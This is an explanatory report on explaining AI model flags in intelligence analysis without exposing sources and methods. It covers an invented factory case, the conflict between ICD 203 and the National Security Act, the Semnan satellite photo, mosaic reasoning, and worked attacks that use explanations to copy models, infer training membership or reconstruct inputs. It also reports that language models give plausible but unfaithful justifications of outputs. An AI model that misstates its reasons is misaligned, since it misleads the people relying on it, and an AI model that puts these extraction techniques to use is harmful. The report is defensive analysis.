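# Explaining AI Model Outputs While Protecting Intelligence Sources and Methods

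## Why explaining a model's flag can expose a secret

Intelligence services collect far more images, messages and records than their staff can read, so they use AI models to pick out what deserves a look. A flag is a model output that marks a person, place or object as worth attention. Whoever has to act on a flag will want an explanation, meaning any statement or data given with the flag about why the model produced it. But a good explanation can often help a reader identify the service's sources and methods, which are the people, sensors, accesses and techniques it uses to obtain and process information. Officials who explain flags have to decide how much of the reason each reader may see, and then whether what is left still explains the flag.

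The US military already uses software of this kind routinely. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that one such product, the Maven Smart System, had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the military's AI chief.

### A flagged factory

In an invented case, a model run by a US intelligence service flags an industrial site on the edge of a port city. The owner has registered the site as a fertiliser works, but the model scores it 0.94 out of 1 as a probable producer of missile fuel, above the service's flagging threshold of 0.80. Radar satellites, which work through cloud and darkness, supplied images of the yard. The service also intercepted emails from the owner's purchasing office and bought shipping records for the port from a commercial vendor.

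Five readers ask why the model raised a flag. An analyst with access to everything needs to know whether to believe the score. A policy official with a lower clearance is deciding whether to sanction the owner. A foreign partner's service would have to stop a cargo in its own waters based on the flag. A judge hears the owner's suit after the sanctions take effect. An overseer, perhaps from an inspector general's office, wants to know whether the model works and whether the service used it lawfully.

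A model of this sort is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, often called weights. Its inputs are the images, emails and shipping records for the one site it is assessing. Its training data are the earlier examples its developers used to set the weights, say several hundred sites whose purpose the service already knew. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the model's scores match the known answers. Nobody writes a rule that mixers plus night deliveries indicate missile fuel production, so there is no rule to look up when a reader asks for the reason. Someone has to work out the reason afterwards, using one of several methods.

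### What can count as an explanation

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. A common method is SHAP, which Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, trace to a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP compares the model's expected scores when different subsets of the inputs are known. Suppose the expected score is 0.10 when no inputs are known. Adding the emails raises the score by 0.30 if neither of the other inputs is known, by 0.48 if only the radar images are known, by 0.36 if only the shipping records are known, and by 0.60 if both are known. SHAP averages these gains over every order in which the three inputs could be added, so the first and last gains each have a weight of one third and the middle two each have a weight of one sixth. This gives the emails a contribution of 0.44.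 If the same calculation gives 0.29 for the radar images and 0.11 for the shipping records, the three contributions and the starting 0.10 add up exactly to the model's score of 0.94.

Saliency maps apply a similar idea to images by highlighting the regions where a change would most affect the score. In the example, the map highlights a row of tanks by the north fence. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says users find such maps intuitive, but that it is difficult to match people's understanding of a system to how it performs. The map doesn't show whether the tanks' number, shape or position mattered, so the viewer has to guess.

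A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. An example might be that without the March order for industrial mixers, the score would have been 0.71 and the service would have raised no flag. Other methods cite past cases, either examples that resemble the new one or the training records estimated to have most influenced the result. They might show that this site resembles a plant in another country that the service identified in 2021.

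The fifth kind of explanation, a paragraph written by a language model, is the easiest to read but also the hardest to trust. The model can write fluently about why the site looks suspicious, but its explanation may lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually drove the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites experiments in which language models confidently gave plausible justifications for predictions that had quite different causes, and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the literature. The two reviews rely partly on the same experiments from 2023, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent findings, and the models tested are long out of date. The concern still applies to newer models, because many different explanations can fit any one output, and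 the quality of the writing does not show whether an explanation is correct.

A reader also can't tell where a prose explanation came from. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) points out that attribution scores are not sentences. A person or a system must put them into words before most people can use them. "The purchasing pattern weighed most heavily" could therefore be a rendering of the measured 0.44 or a language model's guess. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls an explanation introspective if its content comes from the process that made the decision, and a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from a system watching that process from outside. By this definition, even SHAP produces post-hoc rationalisations, since it infers the contributions by varying the inputs. It does at least measure the model's behaviour, which a language model's guess need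 not do.

### Two duties that collide

US intelligence analysts have to show the grounds for their judgments. The governing rule is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, analytic products should identify the sources and methodologies behind their judgments and describe the quality and credibility of both. They should also explain what makes a judgment uncertain, separate the underlying information from the analyst's assumptions, and support each judgment with coherent reasoning.

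A flag does not meet those standards by itself. In the directive, "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 per cent, and the model's score of 0.94 appears to fit. But an analyst may translate the score into that term only after finding out how often sites with such scores turned out to make missile fuel. The intelligence agencies have themselves linked these standards to AI. Their 2020 guide for staff, the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, includes the question of whether a model's level of explainability conforms to ICD 203, and a later ODNI directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, refers to ICD 203 on analytic bias.

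The opposing duty comes from the National Security Act, which requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect "intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure" (section 3024(i) of govinfo's *Title 50*). The Director must also set requirements for preparing intelligence products with the source information removed, so that they can be shared as widely as possible, at the lowest possible classification or none. This is usually done with a tearline, a portion of a report that gives the substance under looser controls. Only the Principal Deputy Director can exercise these powers on the Director's behalf.

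The directive calls for a description of the sources, while the statute calls for versions that omit them. Congress anticipated this conflict, and the same section of the statute requires the Director to set up procedures for resolving conflicts between the need to share intelligence and the need to protect its sources. For human spies, there is a long-standing solution. ICD 203 lets an analyst describe a source's access, motives and possible bias, so a reader can learn that the source is well placed and usually right without learning who it is. Feature attribution is harder to treat this way because the identity of the important source is the whole content of the explanation. If an editor removes "emails" from "emails, 0.44", the reader can't tell what the number refers to.

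The statute forbids unauthorised disclosure, so whether a disclosure is lawful depends on who reads it. Executive Order 13526, to which the Act refers, sets three levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do. Some intelligence is also held in compartments, each with its own list of people admitted to a particular source or technique, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to them. Access also depends on need-to-know. The CIA historian Gary Keeley explains in *The Imperative of Intelligence Services to Protect from Exposure the Sources* (2022) that a service withholds some of its sources even from its own officers if they do not work on the matter.

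Suppose the intercepted emails in the example are Top Secret and compartmented, the radar images are Secret, and the shipping records are unclassified. The analyst is allowed to see all three contributions to the score. The policy official, who is cleared to Secret, is allowed to see only those of the radar images and shipping records, which together explain the smaller part of the score.

### What an explanation can give away

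Keeley argues for secrecy on the grounds that a target that discovers how a service is watching it will act to stop the watching, for example by arresting the informant, changing or rerouting its encrypted signals, or keeping its trucks indoors when the satellite is due. For this reason, intelligence officers commonly hold that the way a service got a piece of information can deserve more protection than the information itself. Such reactions are plausible, although the essay supports the argument with simple illustrations and no documented cases. Keeley's further claim that only the service can judge when disclosure has become safe is more open to dispute. If that claim is applied to a model's flag, the organisation whose model is under question decides how much to explain.

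Explaining a flag can expose collection capability and, when the flag comes from an AI model, the training data and the model's internals too. Researchers outside intelligence have identified much the same risks. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and sorted them by the attacker's goal: copying the model, finding out whether a given record was in its training data, or reconstructing private information, including the inputs behind a particular result. For an intelligence service, those inputs are what it has collected. The table applies this to the factory.

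| Explanation of the flag | What a hostile reader could take from it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: emails 0.44, radar 0.29, shipping 0.11 | The service reads the purchasing office's mail and gets more from it than from its satellites | Collection capability |
| Radar image with the tanks highlighted | How small an object the radar can pick out, and roughly when it passed over | Collection capability |
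| Counterfactual: no flag without the mixer order | Which purchase to hide next time, and one point close to the line between flag and no flag | Collection capability and model internals |
| Similar case: the plant identified in 2021 | The service knows about the other plant and holds a file on it | Training data |
| Reasons written by a language model | Any detail from the material given to the language model, in plain words | Any of the three |

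Oksuz and colleagues observe that explanations are useful because they reveal structure that a bare score does not, and that an attacker wants the same structure. The leaks are therefore not a result of careless design. They also found no kind of explanation that is dangerous in every setting. The risk depends on what the explanation contains, how the attacker gets it and what the attacker already knows. Most of the studies they reviewed attacked ordinary models of images or tables of personal data, often with hundreds or thousands of queries. Those attacks prove that explanations can leak, but they are weaker evidence about a secret model whose explanations reach a judge one at a time. The risk in the email row of the table is clear without such research, because one sentence read once by the wrong person would be enough to end the collection.

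### "Cannot say" and "may not say"

A reader may get no explanation of a model's flag because nobody knows why the model produced it, or because someone who knows isn't allowed to tell that reader. People often confuse these two obstacles, and official language makes it easy to do so. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* promise transparency to customers and the public "within the bounds of security, technology, and releasability". That phrase groups two limits on what an official is allowed to say, security and releasability, with a limit on what anyone is able to explain, technology.

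Ben Huebner, then ODNI's chief of civil liberties, privacy and transparency, spoke to reporters when the agencies published their AI guidance in July 2020. According to C4ISRNET, he said that if a cabinet member asks how the agencies know something, a briefer can never reply, "We don't really know, that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us." The written framework, which the U.S. Intelligence Community still lists among its AI guidance, is less strict: it calls for explainable methods "to the extent practicable", which leaves room for the reply Huebner ruled out.

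The framework also prepares staff to answer the question "How do you know this?" Its prompts cover the datasets and tools behind the output, how the agency measured accuracy, and whether anyone verified the results independently. Good answers would give the policy official grounds to rely on the model without explaining why it flagged this particular factory. A service could have an excellent record of the model's past performance and still be unable to explain a particular flag, so it ought to tell readers whether it is offering evidence of past performance or an explanation of the flag.

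Secrecy and the lack of a faithful explanation need different remedies. A higher clearance can overcome secrecy, and so can sanitisation, which means rewriting intelligence to convey its substance without revealing its source. Neither helps if no faithful explanation exists. In that case, the remedy is better methods, more testing, or a simpler model. The natural way to tell which obstacle applies is to see whether the analyst with full access can obtain an explanation that stands up to testing. If so, secrecy is what keeps it from the other four readers. If not, clearing the judge for every compartment would not produce one.

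An explanation can be both unfaithful and redacted, and the redaction then hides the unfaithfulness. Suppose a language model writes an unfaithful account of the factory flag, and an editor removes the classified details before sending it to the policy official. The official, who cannot tell whether the missing specifics were withheld or never existed, assumes they are classified and trusts the flag more than is justified. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls opaque AI inside secret national security work a "double black box".

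## Judging what an explanation reveals about collection

Suppose the analyst with full access obtains an explanation of the factory flag that stands up to testing. Before anyone else reads it, an officer has to work out what the site's owner would learn from a copy. Assuming a leak is pessimistic, since most authorised readers will never pass the explanation on, but the harm comes from what the owner learns. The owner can also learn more from it than anyone else, because the owner knows what goes on in the yard and who emailed whom, and can check every detail against the company's records.

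### Reading the draft as the target would

Suppose the draft gives the score of 0.94, the emails' contribution to it and the counterfactual about the March mixer order. It adds that emails between the purchasing office and a supplier of industrial mixers rose from 37 in February to 148 in March, and that a radar image taken at 02:10 on 14 March shows six tanks, each 3.2 metres wide, by the north fence.

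For each element of the explanation, the officer asks which sensor or access could have produced it, whether the owner already knows the service has that access, and what the owner could change in response.

| Element of the draft | What could have produced it | What the owner probably knows already | What the owner could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named input: email volume | Interception, a break-in to the mail server, or an informant in the office | Nothing specific | Stop ordering by email |
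| Image crop: the tanks | A radar satellite that can separate objects of that size | Such satellites exist, but perhaps not how sharp this one is | Put a metal roof over the tanks |
| Time: 02:10 on 14 March | Whichever satellite was over the port at that minute | Any orbits that hobbyists have published | Work between passes |
| Place: the north fence | The same satellite, looking from a side that leaves the fence in view | The layout of the yard | Move the tanks behind a building |
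| Precision: 37 and 148 emails | Access to nearly all of the office's mail | The true number of emails | Move to whatever channel the service missed |
| Confidence: 0.94 | More evidence than the tanks alone would supply | How suspicious the site looks from outside | Search for the hidden source |
| Counterfactual: the mixer order | The emails, the supplier, a bank or a customs office | That all of these hold a record of the order | Split the order among several buyers |

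An element of an explanation is more dangerous when fewer sources could have supplied it. The email count is the most damaging entry because only someone with access to the mail could have counted the messages. A customs office or a talkative supplier could have told the service about the mixers, so the owner who reads about that order has several suspects.

Precision makes this worse because the owner can check an exact figure against the office's own records. If the draft says 148 messages and the office sent 148, the owner can infer that the service is reading everything. If the office sent 160, the owner can look for the missing twelve and may find that they all went out from one manager's phone. The owner would then know of a channel that the service can't see. "A sharp rise in March" would help the policy official nearly as much without giving the owner a number to check.

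The counterfactual exposes a source, but the greater danger is that it shows the plant's owner what to hide and how much hiding it would lower the score, in this case by 0.23. The harm depends on whether the owner can act on that information. A plant that makes missile fuel can't do without mixers, but it can buy them through other companies. *Classification of Intelligence Information*, an account of US classification practice published by the Federation of American Scientists, observes that defeating a technical collection system costs much less than building one, which favours the target.

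### What outsiders read from one photograph

A case from 2019 shows how much readers can learn from the image, time and place entries of such a table. On 29 August a rocket exploded on its launch pad at a space centre near Semnan in Iran. The next day President Trump posted a picture of the damaged pad on Twitter. *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (Brumfiel, 2022) reports that the picture was a photograph of a printed briefing slide from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. The image was so sharp that some specialists thought a drone had taken it.

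Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker, explained on his blog SatTrackCam (2019) how he and others found the source. A round launch pad seen from an angle looks like an ellipse, and the ratio of its short axis to its long one is the sine of the viewing angle. Langbroek measured the ellipse and got an angle of about 46 degrees. Hobbyists had been tracking USA 224, a secret US satellite, with backyard telescopes, and their orbit data showed it passing almost directly over the site that day. Moving south, it would have had a 46-degree view of the pad at 09:44:21 Universal Time, from 385 kilometres away.

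Langbroek used the shadows as a separate check on the time. One mast's shadow lined up with an access road, whose direction he could measure on a public map. The sun was in the matching position at 09:46:25, two minutes from the first answer and within measurement error. A second astronomer, Cees Bassa, independently calculated very similar viewing angles.

Someone had blacked out a corner of the slide before the picture went out. Langbroek thought the box probably held the time, the satellite's name and its position. If so, the redaction removed those details but left enough in the image to work them out again. An officer makes the same mistake by deleting "02:10 on 14 March" from the factory draft but leaving in a crop that shows shadows, or a docked ship whose movements are public.

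The resolution was harder to determine. Langbroek calculated a theoretical limit of just under 10 centimetres from the reported 2.4-metre width of the satellite's mirror, without using the photograph. Quartz's *What we can learn from the spy satellite image Trump tweeted* estimated the image's resolution at about 10 centimetres per pixel, while Pollack (2019), in *How Trump Used Classified Intel to Troll Iran*, thought it might be only a few centimetres. The photograph mainly showed that the satellite comes close to what its optics allow, despite the blur from the atmosphere and its own speed. Melissa Hanham, an imagery specialist quoted in KPBS's *Amateurs Identify U.S. Spy Satellite Behind President Trump's Tweet* (2019), expected adversaries to study how the sensor and the later processing achieve this.

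Iran's English-language state broadcaster, Press TV (2019), reported the satellite's name and the size of its mirror on 1 September. Robert Cardillo, who ran NGA until early that year, told Brumfiel he was certain that other countries had learned from the picture. But he said he was assuming that Russia and Iran had studied it, and some experts told Quartz that adversaries could learn little from it. Neither Cardillo nor these experts named anything that Iran later hid because of the picture. The case is strong evidence that readers can trace an image to its source, but it provides little evidence about what they do afterwards.

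### Did a satellite photograph teach India to hide?

India is the usual example of a target adapting in the way Keeley described. In late 1995 US satellites picked up activity at Pokhran, the desert site where India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. The Christian Science Monitor's *India Reignites Atomic Debate* reported that workers were clearing debris from a shaft 328 feet deep. Declassified emails that Burr (2013) edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that US officials were puzzled by cables that kept changing shape, and that one official called the pictures "clear as mud".

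In December the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, warned the Indian government against a test. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), the Indians asked why Washington thought they were planning one, and Wisner showed them satellite imagery of vehicles and equipment on the move. He was explaining to the target, in person, why it had been flagged. The State Department had hoped to keep the matter private, but the *New York Times* had the story by 15 December, five days after the department sent its instructions. India did not conduct a test that winter.

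On 11 May 1998, under a new government, India set off three nuclear devices at Pokhran and took Washington by surprise. Clark describes how India hid the preparations. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking place by dawn. They covered the shafts with netting and the cables with sand and plants. Scientists travelled under false names and wore army fatigues on site, and radio operators used code words, calling one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal". At the Chandipur missile range, on the far side of the country, India made preparations for a minor test look like those for a major one, to draw satellites away from Pokhran.

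In 1998 India hid vehicles, shafts and cables, the same kinds of evidence that had drawn attention in 1995. Clark concludes that Wisner's protest gave India an "excellent understanding" of the signs that US analysts looked for. Best (1998) was more cautious in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress written three months after the tests, saying only that the protest "may have" given India some insight. The two accounts aren't independent, since both draw on reporting by the same two journalists in the *New York Times* of 25 May 1998. Burr says that India learned from 1995 "and other earlier episodes".

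India also had ways to learn that did not depend on Wisner. Anyone can use published orbits to calculate when a satellite will pass overhead. An analyst who did so for FAS (1998) found that the test fell in the middle of a gap in coverage, with no US satellite in a position to observe the site for another two and a half hours. An Indian account in The Week (2018) says secrecy and minimal activity at the site were fundamental, and any planner might have thought of those precautions without Wisner's help. The code words and false names guarded against eavesdroppers and informants, and India would not have learned about those threats from a satellite photograph.

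Better hiding doesn't fully explain the surprise either. Diamond (1998) reported in *India able to evade satellites* that the first clear signs of a test appeared in the imagery the night before, but none of the analysts responsible for India was on alert. A review led by retired admiral David Jeremiah found that the agencies collected far more pictures than they could read. Best adds that analysts tended to discount moves that looked irrational to them, even though the new governing party had promised nuclear weapons in its manifesto.

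The evidence shows that India hid its preparations better after the disclosure, and that the photograph probably helped it choose what to hide. It doesn't show that the United States would have had warning in 1998 if Wisner hadn't shown the photograph. The benefit of showing it is just as uncertain. Many observers credit the protest with stopping the 1995 test, but a State Department assessment from January 1996 suggested that the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, had let his scientists prepare without meaning to authorise a test.

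The Indian case is useful to the officer with the factory draft because it shows the difference between a warning and the evidence behind it. From the words "We believe you are preparing a test" alone, India would have learned that someone was watching, but the photograph also showed which objects to move before sunrise.

### Pieces that are harmless alone

The check so far covers one explanation at a time, but a target may collect several. Combining releases that are each harmless alone can expose a secret, which is known as the mosaic effect. US law recognises this effect. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of both the researchers and the institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, its programme of research into drugs and brainwashing. The institutions' names needed protection because an observer who knew the project and the university could often deduce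 the scientist's name.

The opinion went well beyond universities. It gave the Director of Central Intelligence power to withhold "superficially innocuous information" that might lead an observer to a source, and it told judges to defer to the Director, who, unlike them, sees the whole picture. In one of its examples, anyone could subscribe to an obscure technical journal from Eastern Europe, but revealing that the CIA did so could ruin the journal's value. The Court even thought it conceivable that explaining why something must stay secret could inform a foreign intelligence service.

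A model's explanations make the problem worse because they all have the same format. Suppose the service flags 40 sites in a year, and each explanation includes the contribution of every input, the time of the radar image, a crop and a counterfactual. Someone who obtains all 40 can compare them field by field. Sorting the image times by region gives a rough timetable of the satellite's passes, including the hours when it never passes over. The smallest object in any crop shows that the radar can pick out objects that small, and possibly smaller ones. If the email entry is empty for nine sites, and all nine use the same mail provider, the service probably can't read that provider's mail, and the owners of the other 31 sites could switch to it.

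No single row contains that last secret. A human analyst writing 40 paragraphs would leave emails out of some for reasons of style or space, so an omission would reveal little. In a fixed format, both empty and blacked-out cells are informative. A large enough set of rows can also help an outsider reconstruct the model, which is a separate danger with its own defences.

Combining records used to require a staff working patiently. In a thesis described in HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, argues that AI can now combine large numbers of government releases. The officer therefore needs a log of which explanations have already been released, to whom, and about which source. The officer then has to check a new draft both on its own and together with the logged explanations, in case adding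 it would reveal a pattern that they don't yet show.

### An argument without a natural limit

Critics of mosaic reasoning object that it can justify withholding anything, though they rarely deny that the effect exists. Justice Thurgood Marshall raised this objection in *Sims*, in a separate opinion that Justice William Brennan joined. He called the class of protected information "boundless" because an observer might learn something about where the CIA gets its information from almost any paper in its files. Even road maps and telephone books seemed to qualify. Marshall would have protected sources who had an express or implied promise of confidentiality, along with information that could lead to them. The agency could classify other material and defend the classification before a judge.

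The legal scholar David Pozen accepts the mosaic theory as "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in ways nobody could prove wrong, according to the abstract of his 2005 article, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) notes that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that governments usually offer it as an argument.

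The objection is right about the loose form of the claim, since a hostile service might combine any sentence an agency releases with something else, even the sentence that the factory stands near a port. But the claim in *Sims* was specific, that someone who knew about a particular project could identify the scientist from the university. An officer who wants to withhold part of an explanation can meet the same standard by writing down which released item, combined with which known fact, exposes which source, and what the target would then do. If the officer can't do this, the reader should get the detail. The written reasoning would itself be secret, as the U.S. Supreme Court foresaw, but a cleared reviewer could still reject it.

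Agencies can also test the claim. In a 2019 opinion, the appeals judge Williams recalled that in 1982 the FBI's director had described such a test, "Operation Mosaic", which examined what seemingly innocuous releases could reveal. A service could run a similar test on flags by giving the 40 explanations to a team with no access to the sources and seeing whether it identifies the mail provider. Success would show that the explanations can expose the provider, but failure would be weaker evidence that they can't, because a foreign service may have other information that the team lacks.

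### Secrets the target already knows

The most practical way to limit this caution is to ask what the target already knows. A secret is real if releasing it would tell the target something new, and nominal if it is still classified but the target has it or can buy it. Withholding a nominal secret deprives the authorised reader of an explanation and protects very little.

The Semnan photograph contained both kinds. The explosion was not secret, because researchers in Washington had seen the smoke a day earlier in pictures from Planet, a commercial satellite company, as Pollack recounts. The orbit of USA 224, the satellite that took the photograph, was officially secret, but hobbyists could predict its passes to within seconds. Planet's pictures showed objects down to 3 metres across, and another company's satellite reached 46 centimetres, according to Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos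 reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad*. The best commercial images of the time reached about 30 centimetres. The secret that the photograph revealed was USA 224's ability to show finer detail than that, down to about 10 centimetres.

Such gaps shrink as commercial satellites improve. Cardillo told Brumfiel that the classification of satellite images had loosened over his career for this reason. While in office, he often suggested releasing a commercial picture in place of a secret one. But an image can stay officially classified long after it becomes public. NGA took three years and a Pentagon-wide review to declassify an image that the president had already sent to more than 60 million followers, and it still blacked out many details on the slide. The law permits this delay, since *Sims* held that one Director's decision to release information does not bind the next.

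Earlier leaks are a less reliable guide than current commercial products, because an old leak shows what an old sensor could do. SatTrackCam notes that pictures from the same family of satellites had reached the press in 1984 and 2016, but the one published in 2016 dated from 2009, two years before USA 224 went into orbit.

By this reasoning, the officer can keep part of the factory draft. If a company sells radar images that clearly show a 3.2-metre tank, the officer can keep the crop after blurring it to match the commercial images and removing the time. The officer has to remove the email count because no comparable data is sold commercially.

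The shipping records are the hardest call because an agency's use of a public source can still be secret. Anyone can buy them, as anyone could subscribe to the journal in *Sims*. Jennifer Sims, a former State Department intelligence official unconnected with that ruling, has argued that even findings from open sources should stay secret if they give policymakers an advantage. Aftergood (2008), in *An Argument for Open Source Intelligence Secrecy*, doubted that many such findings contain anything that disclosure would spoil. For this factory, the answer depends on how the owner could respond. The owner can't withdraw the port's records, and any exporter expects officials to look at them. But if the draft identifies the entry in the cargo declarations that raised the score, the owner will probably change it in the next declaration. The draft can keep "Shipping records, 0.11" but should leave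 out the name of the entry.

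## Judging and limiting what explanations reveal about the model and its training data

The edited draft no longer leads the owner to the intercepted mail, but it still reveals something about how the model scores a site, which can also be worth stealing. An owner with a working copy of the model could test disguises on a computer, such as roofing over the tanks or splitting the mixer order, and change the real yard only once the copy's score fell below 0.80.

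Explanations can help an attacker copy a model (model extraction), identify its training records (membership inference) or reconstruct private information (model inversion).

Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found 57 studies on explanations and privacy from 2019 to 2024. The September 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues is narrower and more current. Of its 25 studies, 13 deal with extraction, nine with membership inference and four with inversion, with one study counted in two categories. The studies used civilian data such as handwritten digits, census records, home-loan applications and photographs of everyday objects. The review lists no test on an intelligence service's model. The closest is an attack on cybersecurity models.

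### Dividing out the weights

In the simplest kind of leak, a reader works out a model's weights by division. Suppose a model multiplies each of three inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are 0.8, -0.3 and 1.5, and the inputs for one site are 2, 1 and 4. The contributions are then 1.6, -0.3 and 6.0, and the score is 7.3. A reader who has the contributions and knows the inputs can recover the whole model from this one explanation by dividing each contribution by its input: 1.6 / 2 = 0.8, -0.3 / 1 = -0.3 and 6.0 / 4 = 1.5.

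Someone who knows the weights but not the inputs can also recover an input by division: 6.0 / 1.5 = 4. A reader who knows either the model or the site can therefore use the same three numbers to learn about the other.

SHAP, the method in the factory example, makes the weights slightly harder to recover because it measures each input against an average. In a model this simple, with inputs that vary independently, the SHAP contribution is the weight times the difference between the input and its average. If the third input averages 1, its contribution is 1.5 × (4 - 1) = 4.5, and dividing by 4 gives the wrong weight. A reader can still find the weight with a second explanation, for a site whose third input is 6 and whose contribution is 7.5. The contributions differ by 3.0 and the inputs by 2, so the weight is 1.5. The reader can then work out that the average is 1, which is a fact about the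 service's data.

The factory model has no single email weight to recover, because adding the emails raised its score by 0.30 when it had no other inputs and by 0.60 when it had both of the others. To copy such a model, an attacker needs many answers, preferably for inputs the attacker chooses.

### How much the explanation adds

An attacker could have copied the three-weight model without any explanation. The inputs 2, 1 and 4 give a score of 7.3. Raising the first input to 3 raises the score to 8.1, so the first weight is 0.8. Two more queries give the other two weights. The attack takes four queries with scores alone and one with an explanation.

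Oksuz and colleagues call this difference marginal leakage and define it as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) - M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M measures how well the attack A succeeds, o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows and Q is the number of queries. Everything except the explanation must be the same on both sides. Researchers can also fix the level of success and compare the number of queries needed to reach it, as in the example.

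Many published attacks fail this condition because they introduce an explanation and a better attack method together. In one attack the review discusses, Liu and colleagues used explanations to decide which parts of a photograph to blur, then watched how the model's confidence fell. This identified training photographs far better than earlier attacks did, but the attack still did much better than those when they chose the parts without any explanation. An officer deciding whether to release an explanation needs to know Δ, because the attacker will have the better method either way.

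### Copying a more complex model

Some explanations report the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input changes. If a model just multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals them all. Smitha Milli and three colleagues extended this result to small neural networks in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). To recover a network with d inputs and one layer of h internal units, an attacker needs on the order of h log h queries if the model returns gradients, and at least on the order of d × h if it returns only labels. For 1,000 inputs and 100 units, ignoring constant factors, that is about 460 gradient queries or at least 100,000 label queries.

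Their experiments showed a similar gap. A copy of a network that reads handwritten digits needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold. In a later attack on a model that classifies photographs of everyday objects, the attacker had no suitable images to start from. Gradients reduced the number of queries needed for an 81 per cent accurate copy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still far more than any analyst could submit unnoticed.

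Each counterfactual helps an attacker copy the model by showing where part of the line between flag and no flag runs. Aïvodji and colleagues copied a model trained on US census records, knowing only the distribution of values in each column. After 1,000 counterfactual queries, their copy agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time. Later researchers also asked for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gave them a point on each side of the line. Others have exactly recovered decision trees, which are models built from a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Giving users several varied counterfactuals makes the explanation more helpful, but it also shows an attacker more of the line.

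Yan and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement in this group of how much explanations leak beyond what predictions already reveal, and they found a more modest effect. They compared copies trained on a model's predictions alone with copies trained on both predictions and explanations. The explanations added 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits and 9.25 on photographs of everyday objects. A hundredfold reduction in queries is possible, but it depends on the attacker getting something close to a raw gradient from a fairly simple model.

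All these attackers could also submit any inputs they liked, which the factory's owner can't do. To test each input, the owner would have to alter the yard, wait for the satellite and guess from the government's behaviour whether the flag had gone away. The greater risk comes from someone with an account on the system, such as a contractor.

### Finding out which sites the model learned from

If the owner of another plant learns that the plant was among the factory model's training examples, the owner knows that the service has identified it.

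Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, explained how an ordinary attribution can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to push the boundary between the model's possible answers away from the training examples, so the model is usually more certain about those than about new ones. The contributions of different inputs vary more near the boundary, so the attacker computes their variance and guesses that the record was a training example if the variance is low. The distance to the nearest counterfactual can be used similarly, since a long distance suggests a training record.

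These attacks vary greatly in strength. Pawelczyk and colleagues used counterfactual distances and did little better than guessing in several tests on census and diabetes records, but on home-loan applications they found 5.13 per cent of the training records at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. If half of 2,000 candidate records were training records, the attack would correctly flag about 51 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. In a realistic search, training records would be a far smaller share of the candidates. If the service had trained its model on 300 of a region's 30,000 industrial sites, the attack would flag about 15 sites correctly and 297 wrongly. That list would be useless for finding out what the service knows about the region, although the owner of a listed plant would have some reason to worry.

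Two papers report stronger results, but both call for caution. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, attacked a model trained on brainwave recordings, and counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, attacked seven common explanation methods on photographs of everyday objects and identified between 0.95 and 10.38 per cent of the training images at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. For these figures, they prepared the attack on outside images from a different source than the training images, so part of its success may come from telling the two kinds of picture apart. When they used images from the same source, the attack identified no more than 0.52 per cent.

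Averages also hide the records most at risk. Shokri and colleagues found that unusual records influence a model more and are easier to expose. For an intelligence service, an unusual record might describe the only plant of its design, which could also be the plant that took the most effort to find.

An explanation that cites similar cases reveals training records directly, without a statistical attack. Shokri and colleagues used well-chosen queries to recover almost the whole training set of some models that gave influential training examples as reasons. The factory draft should therefore leave out the comparison with the plant identified in 2021 unless the reader is allowed to know about that plant too.

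### Working out what lies behind a report

Inversion attacks need the fewest explanations of the secret itself. Luo and colleagues, whose work the Oksuz review describes, demonstrated inversion on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submits made-up records to learn how the inputs relate to the SHAP contributions, then obtains a report about someone else and uses that relationship in reverse to estimate the person's inputs. The person's record does not have to be in the training data. Toma and Kikuchi proved that for a simple linear model with exact SHAP values, the attacker recovers the inputs without error.

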